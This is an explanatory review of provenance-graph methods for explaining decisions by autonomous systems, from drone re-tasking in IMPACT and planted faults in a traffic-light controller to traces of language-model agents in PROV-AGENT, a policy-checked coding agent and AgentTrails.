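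The developers also describe the case slightly inconsistently. In most places the policy checker sends its warning before the aircraft leaves range, but in one passage it sends the warning after the aircraft has broken the rule. The chain of components is the same either way, but for the operator, a relay that prevents a loss of contact is quite different from one that repairs it. The explanation therefore has to take this detail from the content of the warning, because a graph that recorded only "policy violation" would not show which of the two happened.

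### Restricted zones, withdrawn reports and blocked tasks

The rerouting case uses the same components. While Falcon-42 is flying a mission, the policy checker finds that the aircraft will enter a no-fly zone and publishes a warning. The plan monitor then updates its runtime model, and the violated limit in the model triggers a request for a new task. The task manager creates a rerouting task and executes it immediately if the working agreement allows. Meanwhile, Fusion adds the new zone to the map.

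The developers describe their graph of this case as showing the policy checker generating a violation and the plan monitor then rerouting the aircraft for the operator. Their description omits the task manager, which checks the working agreement and carries out the task. This may be a harmless simplification in a small example, but if an aircraft changed course when the operator thought rerouting needed approval, the investigator would have to start with the task manager, and a graph drawn this way would point to the plan monitor.

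The system can also trace the graph forward from a piece of information. Suppose an operator protecting a base receives a report of hostile forces, and the system sends a vehicle to investigate, but the report turns out to be false. Because the graph connects the report to the mission and the mission to the play, the system can detect that the play no longer has a basis and alert the operator, who can release the vehicle for other work. In the developers' example, the system invalidates the mission and cancels the original play. They also suggest using the graph of a large scenario to find out who supplied the false information.

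This is probably the most practical use of the graph in IMPACT, because the operator doesn't have to remember which of a dozen vehicles depended on which report. It is straightforward when a mission depends on one report. If two independent reports had placed hostile forces at the same spot, the mission would have edges to both, and losing one would not necessarily make it pointless. PROV's edges don't distinguish a mission that needed both reports from one that either report would have justified. An alert that a report behind the mission has changed would be correct in both cases, but automatic cancellation could abandon a mission that still had a good reason. The truth maintenance methods used with the planner SHOP3 can make this distinction.

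The operator may also want to know why a task can't run. The group's pilot chat agent answers by naming the constraints that block it. For example, a play might require a camera when the only free vehicle has none. Like the scaling agent's failure to act, a task that never started leaves nothing to trace back from. The answer depends on the constraints and the state of the vehicles at the time of the request. The chat agent can answer immediately, but an investigator can answer the same question a week later only if someone saved that state.

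### How much the demonstrations prove

The relay case shows that a program can recover a chain across several components from messages alone and turn it into a readable answer. The messages recorded at the hub were sufficient in this case, though one could reasonably expect them to be too sparse to explain anything.

The developers also chose this case, in a system they understood, and nearly every step in its chain happened to be a message. They wrote that the approach could extend to arbitrarily complex situations, but they demonstrated it on one aircraft and one relay. They called their use of provenance very small in scale and reported that large graphs become hard to read. The accounts of these cases include no count of how many of the system's explanations were correct and no evidence of whether operators understood them. Measuring an error rate would require a sample of re-taskings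 that weren't picked for a demonstration and an independent record of what triggered each one.

A chance to collect such figures came in November 2018, at an exercise called Autonomous Warrior in Jervis Bay, Australia. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, lists Australia, Britain, the United States, New Zealand and Canada as the countries involved. Pongracic and colleagues describe two sets of trials of AIM there:

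- In six live trials, an experienced operator ran the system through cases of smuggling, protection of a unit and an attack on a base. Seven military experts watched and rated it.
- In seven simulated trials of an hour each, the experts took the controls themselves and faced 35 tasks and four types of event.

One operator managed 17 vehicles, six of them real. Mission completion averaged more than 92% across the trials, and operators took about 100 seconds on average to respond to an intruder. They also took an average of 69 seconds to answer questions from a commander, and more than 95% of their answers were accurate. Six of the seven experts saw great value in the concept for future operations, and all seven thought it could shorten the response to new events.

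AIM could report provenance on request during this period, and Pongracic and colleagues list this among the features of its narrator. However, all of their results are for the system as a whole. The accuracy of the answers to the commander is the closest measure of understanding, but an operator could have found those answers on the map or in the task list without opening a provenance report. The trials had no group of operators working without the reports, so there is nothing to compare the 95% with. The planned measures also included the number of warnings from the plan monitor and the policy checker, which would at least have shown how often events like the relay came up, but the published results don't give that number.

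The experts' trust in the system "varied somewhat", which the researchers attributed to "the immaturity of the system and/or SME [subject-matter expert] understanding". Better explanations might have raised trust if the experts misunderstood a system that was working properly, but good explanations should have lowered it if the system was unreliable. The results don't separate these two causes, so they can't show whether provenance helped. One expert thought that people would need more practice with the system to build trust and learn its nuances, which is consistent with either cause.

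The group's later publications, including the preliminary work on the interactive timeline, do not fill the gap. In 2022, Lange made a general case for "decision provenance", a record of what went into a decision and who or what made it. Lange argued that people need to trust the artificial intelligence they work with, that trust requires transparency and accountability, and that both require the system to track how its agents reached their decisions.

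The last step is the most convincing, because without some record nobody can say which component re-tasked a vehicle or under whose authority. The claim that transparency leads to trust is an empirical one about operators, and the 2018 trials were the group's best opportunity so far to test it. Lange's abstract describes research on extracting critical information about agents' decisions from the graphs, but gives no measured results.

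The developers of the IMPACT recorder had proposed a quantitative study. The plan monitor would label each finished plan as a success or a failure, and a machine-learning program would try to predict the label from the shape of the plan's provenance graph. Accurate predictions would have shown that the graphs contain information about how plans go wrong, but not that the explanations were correct. The developers noted that they would first have to increase the granularity of the recording, because the existing graphs had too few features to learn from. Lange's 2022 abstract still mentions granularity as something the research has to work around.

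## Experiments with planted faults and recorded runs

The IMPACT recorder received only messages, so it missed what happened inside each component, such as how the plan monitor chose its response to a warning. Reynolds and colleagues at Aston University in Britain instead recorded what happened inside a program. To test the resulting provenance graph, they planted a fault in the program and looked for it in the graph. The survey *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) cites this work.

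### Recording reads and writes

The method needs a program that keeps a runtime model. Such a program bases its decisions on values in the model and writes the results back into it, so a recorder that watches the model can capture what each decision used without recording everything the program does. It works as follows:

1. The developer wraps blocks of code in activity scopes and gives each a name, such as "update traffic lights". Scopes can be nested, and the recorder credits each read or write to the innermost one.
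2. When the program reads a value, the recorder adds a "used" edge from the current activity to that value.
3. When the program writes a value, the recorder creates a new entity, with a wasGeneratedBy edge to the current activity and a wasDerivedFrom edge to the value's previous version.
4. If one activity used a value that another generated, the recorder adds a wasInformedBy edge between them.
5. At the end of each interval, the recorder saves a snapshot of the model and starts a new graph.

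A modelling tool generates the code for every part of the model from one base class. The researchers put the recording in that class, so developers don't have to decide which values to record, as they would with log statements. Developers do decide where the activity scopes go, and the recorder ignores reads and writes outside them.

An investigator can reconstruct the model as it was at any moment by taking the last snapshot before that moment and replaying the writes made between the two. Because each interval has its own snapshot, an operator can delete old intervals without damaging newer ones. However, an activity that runs across a boundary becomes two separate nodes, and a backward walk stops at the boundary unless the query contains code to continue it.

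The researchers first tried the recorder on a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers. It produced 15 graphs small enough to read in full, each with six activities and seven entities.

### The traffic-light experiment

The next program controlled the lights at a simulated four-way junction. The lights follow a fixed sequence of phases, and the controller can end a phase early. At each step of the simulation, which represents about a second, the controller goes through four stages:

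- Monitor: it reads the state of the lights and the number of stationary cars at detectors in the approaching lanes.
- Analyse: it compares each number with a jam threshold and counts the jammed detectors.
- Plan: it may decide to raise or lower the threshold, or to end the current phase.
- Execute: it tries to carry out the plan, but a safeguard blocks changes that would make the lights switch back and forth too quickly.

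The controller adjusts its own threshold, so the same queue of cars can lead to different actions at different times. To explain an action, an investigator needs to know what the threshold was at the time.

The recorder made one graph per step, each with around 18 activity nodes and 30 entity nodes. A typical run lasted about 500 steps, or roughly eight minutes of traffic, and produced about 9,000 activities and 15,000 entities. The researchers had few tools for browsing graphs of this size, so they exported the graphs as text files and searched those.

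They first checked for behaviour they expected. They expected the controller to lower its threshold at an empty junction, and the early graphs contained a wasDerivedFrom edge from a lower threshold to a higher one. Once the threshold reached its minimum of 1, the graph held only one version of it and a plan to lower it again. The controller never carried out that plan, but the graph included it as a node because the controller writes its plans into the model before acting on them. The retailer's scaling agent left no such trace when it failed to add machines.

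To plant the fault, the researchers removed the line that resets the count of jammed detectors to zero. The count could then only rise, so once it passed the level at which the controller tries to end a phase, it stayed above that level for the rest of the run.

Repeated attempts to end a phase left a wasInformedBy edge between a monitoring activity and the executing activity. The researchers searched 500 graph files from each system and found 96 wasInformedBy edges in the working system and 479 in the faulty one. These counts presumably cover only the edge between those two activities, because 500 graphs with 18 activities each would contain far more wasInformedBy edges. If that edge appears at most once per file, it was present in about a fifth of the working system's steps and nearly all of the faulty system's.

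The difference is large, but it comes from one count per system. The simulated drivers vary in how they turn and brake, so the count could change by chance, and without repeated runs it isn't clear by how much. Heavy traffic could also make a working controller end more phases. An engineer who saw only the count of 479 would have needed a normal run for comparison before suspecting a fault.

The graph was more informative about when things went wrong. The researchers searched for the entity that represents the counter and found the step at which it passed its threshold of four. That step's graph contained the analysis activity that had raised the counter, with the jam threshold and queue length it had read. It also contained the previous analysis, which had left the counter unchanged. The researchers then traced the effects to plans to end the phase and raise the jam threshold, and to an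 attempt to carry them out, which the safeguard blocked.

Snapshots before and after the step would have shown only that the counter had risen. The graph showed which activity in between pushed it over the threshold. Reynolds and colleagues concede that snapshots might have been enough for such a simple fault.

### Tracing the fault with database queries

Drawings of the graphs soon became too large and complex to be useful, so the group began querying the database that stored the graphs. For *Towards automated provenance collection for runtime models to record system history* (Reynolds, García-Domínguez and Bencomo, 2020), they also extended the simulation to two junctions, each with its own controller and four detectors. A controller now planned to end a phase if more than two of its detectors were jammed, or if the other controller had just ended one.

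The two controllers shared one model, but each worked on its own copy and saved its changes periodically. The recorder therefore labelled each entity with three items: whose memory held the value, which stored version it came from, and how many times it had changed since. For example, the label (controller 1, 4, 2) means controller 1's copy of stored version 4 after two changes. Without the first item, unsaved values from different controllers could have the same label.

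The researchers planted the same fault and presented the investigation as the first task of a new developer, who has heard that the lights change too often. The developer's query finds each occasion when a phase ended early and follows the record back:

| Point in the walk | Recorded value | Activity that generated it |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Phase ended: true | Executing the end of a phase |
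| The plan it used | End the phase: true | Planning the end of a phase |
| The count the plan used | Jammed detectors: 5 | Counting jammed detectors |

A junction with four detectors can't have five jammed ones, so the developer opens the code for the counting activity and finds that someone has disabled the line that resets the counter. After the repair, the same query returns counts of 3 and 2. A count of 2 isn't enough to end a phase, but in that case the controller had also used a plan to copy its neighbour, which is a valid reason for ending it.

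This works because the named activity leads the developer from a strange value to the right block of code. The fault has no node in the graph because it is a line that didn't run. The developer also has to know how many detectors there are. A counter that never resets may pass through 3 or 4 on its way to 5, and phases that ended at those values would look justified. This query would not expose a fault that produced only plausible values.

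In *Cronista*, named after their recorder, Reynolds, García-Domínguez and Bencomo (2021) repeated the investigation with two kinds of storage, CDO (a repository for software models) and JanusGraph (a graph database). Queries in both led to the impossible count. The person who wrote them was new to both query languages and needed an experienced user's help with the one for CDO. The JanusGraph query was easier because it repeats one pattern, going from a value to the activity that generated it and then to the values that activity used. A drawing tool for JanusGraph slowed down so much on highly connected nodes that it was impractical for a full investigation.

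The main weakness of all these experiments is that the investigators already knew the fault. In the first one, they searched for the signs that a counter without a reset would leave. In the later ones, the new developer is a fictional one in a worked example, and the query already contains the values that lead to the fault. A real newcomer would have to choose which inputs to follow, and the planning activity alone had three inputs. The experiments therefore show that the graph held enough information to connect the symptom with its cause, but not that someone new to the system could use it to find an unknown fault.

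To test that, someone else would have to plant the faults and leave some runs clean. Half the investigators should get only an ordinary log, because a log that printed the counter would also have shown the 5. Reynolds and colleagues call for a study with outside participants, though mainly to check their impression of the two query languages.

### How finely to divide the activities

The researchers first gave the traffic controller one activity for each of the four stages. These few activity nodes were connected to so many entities that the graph was hard to understand, so the researchers divided the stages further. The two-junction version had 16 activity scopes, one for each stage and three more inside each stage.

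Granularity also affects how precise an explanation can be. If an activity reads m values and writes n, a backward walk from any of the n results reaches all m inputs, which gives m × n possible dependencies. For example, if the planning stage reads nine values and writes three, it has 27 possible dependencies when recorded as a single activity, but only nine when recorded as three activities that each read three values and write one.

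The recorder's early rule for wasDerivedFrom drew an edge for each of the m × n input-output pairs. The resulting graphs were unreadable, though the researchers acknowledged that the drawing tool might have been partly responsible. Reynolds's doctoral thesis, *Automated provenance collection of runtime model evolution to enable explanation* (2024), gives another reason for dropping the rule, which is that it assumed every input contributed to every output, and this may be false. The narrower rule avoids this assumption, but anyone who traces an output back through the activity node still can't be sure which inputs contributed to it. Only recording smaller activities reduces this ambiguity.

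The experiments suggested two ways to spot a badly placed boundary. One is to look for an activity with a wasInformedBy edge to itself. It has generated something and then used it, so it can sometimes be split. The other is to check whether a scope is around a loop or inside it. A scope around the whole loop gives one activity with many entities, while a scope inside the loop gives a separate activity for each pass. In the one-junction experiment, each detector had its own analysis activity, so the researchers could tell which one had raised the counter. In the two-junction version, one activity covered the count for all four detectors.

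The length of the interval each graph covers also matters. A graph covering ten steps had 179 activity nodes and 100 entity nodes. Ten separate graphs would have had about 300 entity nodes, but the single graph needed fewer because values that hadn't changed could share a node. The longer graph was more compact, but each entity had more edges, which could make the graph harder to draw.

These choices are easier for someone who knows the program well. Reynolds built the traffic system for the experiment partly to have that knowledge, so the tests don't show how well developers would place the scopes in an unfamiliar system.

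### What the recording cost

Adding the recorder to the two-junction controller took 23 lines of code, which brought the program from 823 lines to 846. That figure leaves out the reusable recorder, which had 943 lines in its first version. The Cronista experiments measured the running costs over ten simulations of each length:

| Average | 200 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
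| Time without recording | 32.67 s | 152.90 s | 753.72 s |
| Time with CDO | 33.31 s | 153.83 s | 765.53 s |
| Time with JanusGraph | 40.87 s | 155.89 s | 758.98 s |
| Controller's peak memory without recording | 10.94 MiB | 11.51 MiB | 14.74 MiB |
| Controller's peak memory with CDO | 18.30 MiB | 55.20 MiB | 227.65 MiB |
| Controller's peak memory with JanusGraph | 17.85 MiB | 36.33 MiB | 127.44 MiB |

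On the longest runs, recording added 1.6% to the run time with CDO and 0.7% with JanusGraph. However, the traffic simulator limited the speed of the runs, and the recorder could work in the background. The researchers thought this largely explained the low overhead in their earlier measurements. A program that reads and writes its model as fast as it can would leave less time for recording in the background.

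Memory is the bigger problem. After 5,000 steps, the controller used 15 times as much memory when recording with CDO as it did without recording, and the figure was still rising. Reynolds and colleagues suspected that the component that builds the graph was responsible and thought they could improve it. The databases needed separate memory, about 560 MiB for CDO and 987 MiB for JanusGraph, which had to hold the whole graph in memory to keep up.

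CDO also used about 36 kilobytes of disk space per step. At one step per second, that comes to 3.1 gigabytes a day for two junctions. The recorder could compress some repetition, such as several reads of the same value by one activity, but a system that runs for months would still have to delete old intervals, which may contain the decision an investigator wants. In the retailer's case, the engineer's choice of threshold in March would have been among the first records deleted.

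These figures all come from one program, built with one modelling toolkit. In the thesis, Reynolds made the recorder less dependent on that toolkit by using aspects, which are pieces of code that a tool inserts at chosen points in another program. Reynolds then applied the recorder to a checkers-playing program built without the toolkit, and measured the overhead over five games with ten runs of each. One database query counted the program's best possible moves, which helps explain why it made a particular move. If only one move had the top score, the scores determined the choice, but if several tied, something else must have decided between them. Reynolds concluded from the two programs that recording takes some extra effort from developers and barely changes a system's speed.

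### Explaining a whole run

The graphs so far explain single events, and other work from the Aston group deals with longer histories. In *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2020), the researchers set out a four-level roadmap for systems that adapt themselves:

1. Forensic self-explanation: the system runs as normal and keeps a log, and people query its history afterwards.
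2. Live explanation: people can query the history while the system is running.
3. External guidance: a person or another program can use the history to steer the system, which records these interventions.
4. Autonomous use of history: the system draws on its own past when it makes decisions.

They placed the provenance graphs of Reynolds and colleagues at Level 1, because the investigations happened after the run. Their own test of Level 2 used a network that copies data between servers to prevent loss. Its control program chooses between a layout that saves energy and one that is more reliable. The program looks ahead, so it may let reliability fall temporarily for a later gain, and an observer might think the fall was a mistake.

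The researchers therefore wrote a query to find past decisions that had looked bad and turned out well. Let S(t) be the estimated degree to which the system meets a requirement at step t, and let α be the target. The query returns every step t for which

S(t) < α, S(t + 1) < S(t), and, for some n ≥ 1, S(t + j + 1) > S(t) for all j from 1 to n.

It found 29 cases in 2,000 steps. For example, the reliability estimate fell from 0.852 at step 719 to 0.841 at step 720, then rose to 0.935 at step 721.

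These cases are weaker evidence of foresight than they look. Because n can be 1, the last condition is met whenever S(t + 2) is higher than S(t), which would sometimes happen by chance. To show that the program had planned the recovery, an investigator would have to compare the recovery with the program's predictions at the time. The investigator could start with the program's estimates of each action's value, which are in the log.

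Live queries also slowed the simulation. It took 37.49 minutes without the history functions and 43.54 minutes with a query that searched the whole history at every step. Marking the relevant moments as they occurred reduced the time to 38.36 minutes. However, this works only for questions that were anticipated, so an unexpected question still requires the slow search.

In *From a Series of (Un)fortunate Events to Global Explainability*, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and Bencomo (2021) distinguish local explanations, which account for one or a few decisions, from global explanations, which describe how a system behaves overall. Local explanations correspond closely to incident-based ones. Their global explanation summarises one recorded run, so it is a kind of scenario-based explanation, though they offer it as a guide to how the system works in general.

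The system in this study controlled two airborne base stations, which moved around to connect as many mobile-phone users as possible. It learned by trial and error, usually choosing the action with the highest estimated value (exploitation) but sometimes trying another (exploration). The researchers labelled each action by checking whether it had the highest estimate. They then built an event graph, in which the nodes are types of event and the edges show how often one follows another. Unlike a provenance graph, it doesn't show what any particular action used.

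The run produced 40,000 versions of the runtime model. The system exploited in 90.99% of them and explored in 9.01%. It exploited 90.98% of the time after an exploring action and 90.96% of the time after an exploiting one. The previous action made almost no difference, as you would expect if the system chose at random with fixed odds at each step. The developers had set it to exploit 90% of the time, so the graph showed that the setting worked.

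The effects on users were similar for both types of action:

| Type of action | More users connected | No change | Fewer users connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting | 14.18% | 71.81% | 14.01% |
| Exploring | 13.15% | 71.45% | 15.40% |

A developer could learn from this that exploring had little short-term downside, which would be hard to see from individual decisions. But the researchers knew about the two modes in advance and hand-wrote the patterns that detect them. The labels are also inferences, so if the system explored at random and happened to pick the action with the highest estimate, the pattern would count it as exploiting.

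Some newer tools query several runs together. For example, *NovaFabric* (2026) records runs of AI agents and marks each link between them as observed or inferred.

### Classifying graphs by their structure

The Aston researchers compared two runs by counting wasInformedBy links, a single feature that they knew to look for. A program can instead count every small pattern in a graph and learn which ones matter. *Provenance Graph Kernel* (Kohan Marzagão, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) develops such a method. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two objects are, in this case two provenance graphs.

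The method gives each node v a "provenance type" of depth h. To find it, the program follows every path of h edges from v. It collects the set of edge labels at each distance, then adds the set of labels on the nodes at the end. For example, the shop's purchase order from the five-node graph has this type at depth 1:

({wasGeneratedBy, wasDerivedFrom, wasAttributedTo}, {activity, entity, PROV agent})

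At depth 2 it has:

({wasGeneratedBy, wasAttributedTo}, {used, wasAssociatedWith, actedOnBehalfOf}, {entity, PROV agent})

The wasDerivedFrom edge disappears at depth 2 because it leads to the stock report, which has no outgoing edges in that graph.

For each graph G, the program counts how many nodes have each type, which gives a list of numbers VEC(G). The similarity of two graphs is the sum of the products of their matching counts, added up over all depths s from 0 to h:

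k(G, G′) = Σₛ VECₛ(G) · VECₛ(G′)

A standard machine-learning method then uses these similarities to sort graphs into classes.

A type consists of sets, so it doesn't record repetition around a node. An activity that used one entity can have the same type as one that used fifty. Ignoring these differences keeps the number of types manageable and makes the method fast.

Kohan Marzagão and colleagues tested the method on six data sets. The two most relevant to the question of what an agent was doing came from a simulation of Pokémon Go, a game in which players catch creatures. In one set, one team targeted the strongest creature, another the weakest and the third the closest. In the other, all three teams targeted the closest creature but had different rules for discarding creatures when their storage was full. The program had to identify a player's team from the graph of that player's actions.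 Each set had 1,200 graphs, and random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

On the targeting rules, the new method was 14 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the best methods of the other kinds. On the discarding rules, it was 7 points more accurate than an earlier method designed for provenance, 3 points more accurate than the fast general methods and about equal to the slow ones. It predicted deaths in hospital slightly less accurately than one general method, but that method took about 200 times as long. On three datasets from a crowd-drawn evacuation map, it did about as well as the general methods.

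The result on targeting suggests that an agent's strategy can give its provenance graph a recognisable shape, even if the strategy itself is not recorded. This supports the idea behind the IMPACT developers' proposed study, in which a program would predict a plan's success from the shape of its graph.

The researchers also used LIME, a technique that changes parts of the input and observes how the prediction responds, to look for the patterns behind the program's classifications. For buildings on the evacuation map, the graphs contained whatever later depended on the building, such as votes on whether someone had drawn it correctly. LIME found that a small number of votes counted towards "trusted" and a larger number towards "uncertain". This pattern is counterintuitive, and LIME did not explain it. People who knew how the mapping system worked explained that it asked for more votes when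 contributors disagreed.

The method would have two drawbacks for an engineer with a faulty traffic controller. It learns from labelled examples, so someone must already have collected runs with and without the fault. It also compares the labels and connections in a graph but ignores the recorded values. It might well separate the faulty runs from the working ones, because their wasInformedBy links differed so much, but it would not detect that a junction with four detectors had reported five jams.

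## Traces of language-model agents

In the traffic experiments, developers could trace a bad decision to a named block of code and repair it. A language-model agent has no separate block of code for each decision. The model reads a long text and writes another, and the software around it treats part of the output as a request to call a tool. To explain an action, an investigator needs the text that the model read at that moment and the source of each part of it.

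### What the record has to cover

Suppose the shop replaces its ordering program with a language-model agent that can read the stock report, search suppliers' websites and place orders. One Monday it orders 400 boxes of paper instead of 40. The mistake could have entered in at least six places:

| Material | What to record | How it could lead to 400 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Everything sent to the model, with the model's version and settings | Someone had edited the instructions |
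| Model outputs | The full text, including any reasoning and requests for tools | The model added a zero |
| Tool calls | The arguments, results and errors | The ordering tool counted in packs of ten |
| Retrieved documents | The passage and its version | A supplier's page gave 400 as the minimum order |
| Memory | Each write and each later read | A note from March described a bulk order as normal |
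| Messages between agents | The sender, recipient and content | A budgeting agent asked for a year's supply |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such records and adds permissions to the list. Like the working agreements in IMPACT, permissions may be the only trace of a human decision behind an action that nobody approved. The review also distinguishes recorders built into the agent's software from recorders that intercept traffic at a boundary, such as the gateway to its tools. A boundary recorder needs no changes to the agent but, like IMPACT's message listener, misses anything that doesn't cross the boundary.

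Wang and colleagues conclude that a detailed log may not provide enough evidence. One reason is that many agents send the model the whole conversation so far at every step, so the tenth call includes the outputs of the previous nine. If nothing drops out of the conversation, a run of n calls has n(n − 1)/2 possible dependencies between calls, or 1,225 for a run of 50. The "used" edges are correct, because the model received all of that text, but they hardly narrow down the reason for any one action.

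An input can influence an action without justifying it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* therefore treats influence and support as separate relations. If the note from March caused the order for 400 boxes but was false, the graph should show that the note influenced the order, but not that it supported it.

### How PROV-AGENT represents a decision

*PROV-AGENT*, from the US national laboratories Oak Ridge and Argonne, extends PROV so that one graph can record both calls to a language model and the ordinary computing around them. Agent software often logs prompts and responses already, but separately from the rest of the workflow, so nobody can trace a response to the data it later affected.

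The extension adds subclasses to PROV's three node types. The main ones are:

| Class | PROV node type | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Activity | An ordinary step, such as a simulation |
| AgentTool | Activity | One run of a tool by the agent |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to a model |
| Prompt and ResponseData | Entity | The text sent to the model and the text returned |
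| AIModel | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings |
| DomainData | Entity | The data that the work is about |
| AIAgent | PROV agent | The software agent responsible |

An AIModelInvocation used a Prompt and an AIModel, and it generated a ResponseData entity, which the graph attributes to the agent. If a tool relied on the model's response, the tool's run wasInformedBy the invocation. The graph records a decision as a DomainData entity, with no separate class for decisions. The tool's run generated this entity, and the graph attributes it to the agent. Keeping the decision separate from the response is useful because the tool's code has to convert the model's text into a machine-usable value and can do so incorrectly.

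Developers record these traces with Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A one-line marker above each tool's function captures its inputs and outputs, and a wrapper around the model saves each prompt, response and setting. The only details the first version records about the agent itself are its identifier and name. The data model can store each tool's version, but unless someone enters it, the graph won't show that a tool changed halfway through a job.

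The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge that builds a part layer by layer. For each layer:

1. Sensors collect data from the printer.
2. A physics model on a high-performance computer simulates what different control choices would do to the coming layers.
3. A scoring program rates each choice.
4. The agent's tool puts the scores into a prompt, along with other context such as earlier decisions and guidance from users, and sends it to GPT-4o.
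5. The tool produces a decision, which controls the printing and becomes an input to the decision for the next layer.

A print can run to thousands of layers, so a mistake on the second layer could influence all the rest.

### Tracing a wrong decision on layer 2

The values in this example are invented. The physics model simulates settings A, B and C for layer 2, and the scoring program gives them 0.62, 0.91 and 0.55 (higher is better). The agent chooses C, even though it scored lowest. An engineer notices this and asks for the prompt and response behind the choice. This request is one of the example queries for PROV-AGENT.

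The query starts at the decision and follows a wasGeneratedBy edge to the run of the agent's tool. From that run, "used" edges lead to the scores, the simulation results and the decision for layer 1, and a wasInformedBy edge leads to the model invocation, which has a "used" edge to the prompt. The scores lead back through the scoring program and the physics model to the sensor data and the original experiment settings.

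A plain backward walk over these relations never reaches the response. The response and the tool's run both point to the invocation that generated the response, so no arrow leads from the decision to the response. The query has to follow one arrow against its direction to retrieve the response.

The engineer can now compare neighbouring records:

| What the engineer finds | Where the error arose |
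|---|---|
| The sensor data are physically impossible | The sensors or their driver |
| The scores don't fit the simulation results | The scoring program |
| The scores are right, but the prompt swaps those for B and C | The code that writes the prompt |
| The prompt is right, but the response recommends C | The model |
| The response recommends B, but the decision is C | The code that reads the response |

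PROV-AGENT's relations include no derivation edge between the scores and the prompt. Both connect to the decision, but an engineer has to compare their contents to find out whether the scores reached the model intact. If the fault is in the model, the engineer can't use the graph to trace it any further, because the whole invocation is one node.

Another query goes forward from the faulty decision. Because each decision feeds the next, it returns every later layer as something to check.

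The evidence for PROV-AGENT is a demonstration in which the queries ran on a workflow that imitates the printing system. The printing system was still under development and had no live connection between the sensors and the simulation. The example begins after someone has identified the wrong decision. It includes no count of how many planted errors an engineer could find with the queries, and no observations from real printing jobs.

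Flowcept's users can also ask for these traces in ordinary language. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, describe an agent that translates a question into a database query. The agent gives the language model a summary of the available fields and how data flow between tasks, rather than the records themselves, so the prompt doesn't grow with the history. They tested it with LLaMA, GPT, Gemini and Claude models on a set of questions with known answers, and demonstrated it on a real chemistry workflow. The benchmark is evidence that the agent can retrieve records, but not that the records explain a decision. If the agent mistranslates a question, it can also return a plausible answer to a different question, so users should be able to see the query.

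### Tying a coding agent's record to a process model

A coding agent edits files, runs tests and tries again until the tests pass. When one stops halfway, a developer often wants to know why it did *not* do something. In *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, Aryan and Ekaputra (2026) built a small coding agent that keeps a record meant to explain this.

The agent follows a flowchart in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes that software can execute directly. The flowchart has stages for running tests, analysing errors, applying a fix and verifying it, with a branch for trying again. Each recorded event includes the identifier of its stage, so a developer can compare the "apply fix" stage across many runs, even if the agent did something different each time. However, the agent's work has to fit a flowchart, and the current version handles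 only one step at a time.

The system answers questions with query templates, which are database queries with blanks for the relevant run or action. The templates differ a lot in what they can establish.

The "why-not" template is the strongest. The software checks each risky step against a list of policies before running it. If a policy forbids the step, the software saves the attempt as an action with the status "blocked", a reason and the policy's identifier. In the example, the agent tried a shell command and the software recorded the reason as "policy: no network commands". The refusal therefore has its own node to trace back from. The template works only for actions that the agent attempted, so it returns nothing if the model never proposed the right fix.

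The "why" template lists a run's actions in order. In the example these are the first tests, the blocked command, the fix and the final tests, with a wasInformedBy edge from each action to the one before it. Aryan and Ekaputra call this a causal chain, but the recorder adds each edge because one action followed another, without checking whether the later action used anything from the earlier one. The graph therefore shows the blocked command as informing the fix, which may be false. A developer who asks why the agent edited the file gets only the information that a good log would contain.

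The "impact" template returns other actions that used the same file. Aryan and Ekaputra describe the results as later effects, but the published query has no condition on time, so it would also return actions from before the edit. The record also represents both reading and editing a file with a "used" edge. Adding a new node for each version of the file, with an edge to the action that generated it, would solve both problems.

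The "what-if" template is meant to show what would happen if one step changed, but so far it only finds the actions that share a file with that step and marks them as candidates for rerunning. Its query is almost the same as the impact template's. The system does not restore the earlier state or rerun the agent, and Aryan and Ekaputra say that a full counterfactual answer is beyond the current system.

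The evaluation measured only speed. On a task the researchers wrote themselves, the agent repaired failing tests in a small Python project in all 15 runs, five under each of three retry settings. The median repair took between 4.2 and 5.5 seconds, depending on the setting. The median query took about 13 milliseconds for "why" and "impact" and 31 for "why-not". The errors and expected fixes were the same in every run, so the test avoided the variability that makes language-model agents hard to explain. The researchers still plan to test whether the answers are correct, whether they help developers and which parts of the system matter.

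### Rebuilding graphs and joining runs

PROV-AGENT and the coding agent both need instrumentation before the run starts. Many people who want an explanation have only the trace that the agent's software happened to save, and these traces have no common format. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that builds a provenance graph from such a trace after the run.

AgentTrails turns each tool call into an activity and each input, output or file into an entity. It then looks for dependencies in three ways:

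- Exact matches: if a call's result contains an identifying string, such as a filename or web address, and a later call's arguments contain the same string, the program draws an edge.
- Candidates: shared search terms, column names or values suggest a weaker link, which the program stores as a possibility.
- Refinements: a language model reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. The program rejects any that refer to missing nodes, break the order of time or join the wrong types of node.

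In symbols, if K(eⱼ) is the set of identifying strings for an entity that call j produced, and refs(cᵢ) is the set of strings in the arguments of call i, an exact edge joins them when

K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i.

The graph marks the three types of edge differently, so a reader can start with the exact ones. Even those can mislead, because the agent could have got the string elsewhere. Also, if an agent overwrites "results.csv" three times, the filename alone doesn't show which version a later call read.

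In one demonstration, an agent had to calculate a transition frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. Related calls were far apart in the trace, but the graph connects them: several constants lead into one intermediate result, which feeds two separate energy calculations that lead to the final answer. The graph is an incident-based explanation of the final number, and a physicist can check its structure much faster than a long transcript.

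AgentTrails can also join several runs of the same task, which suits scenario-based explanation. It summarises each activity by features such as its tool, the structure of its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph and the sources it descends from. For two activities κᵢ and κⱼ, it computes

S(κᵢ, κⱼ) = Σₘ wₘ sₘ(κᵢ, κⱼ),

where each sₘ is a similarity between 0 and 1 on one feature and the weights wₘ add up to 1. Similar activities from different runs become one node, and edges between the same pair of groups become one edge. Each node and edge keeps a count of the runs that support it and a list of which ones they were.

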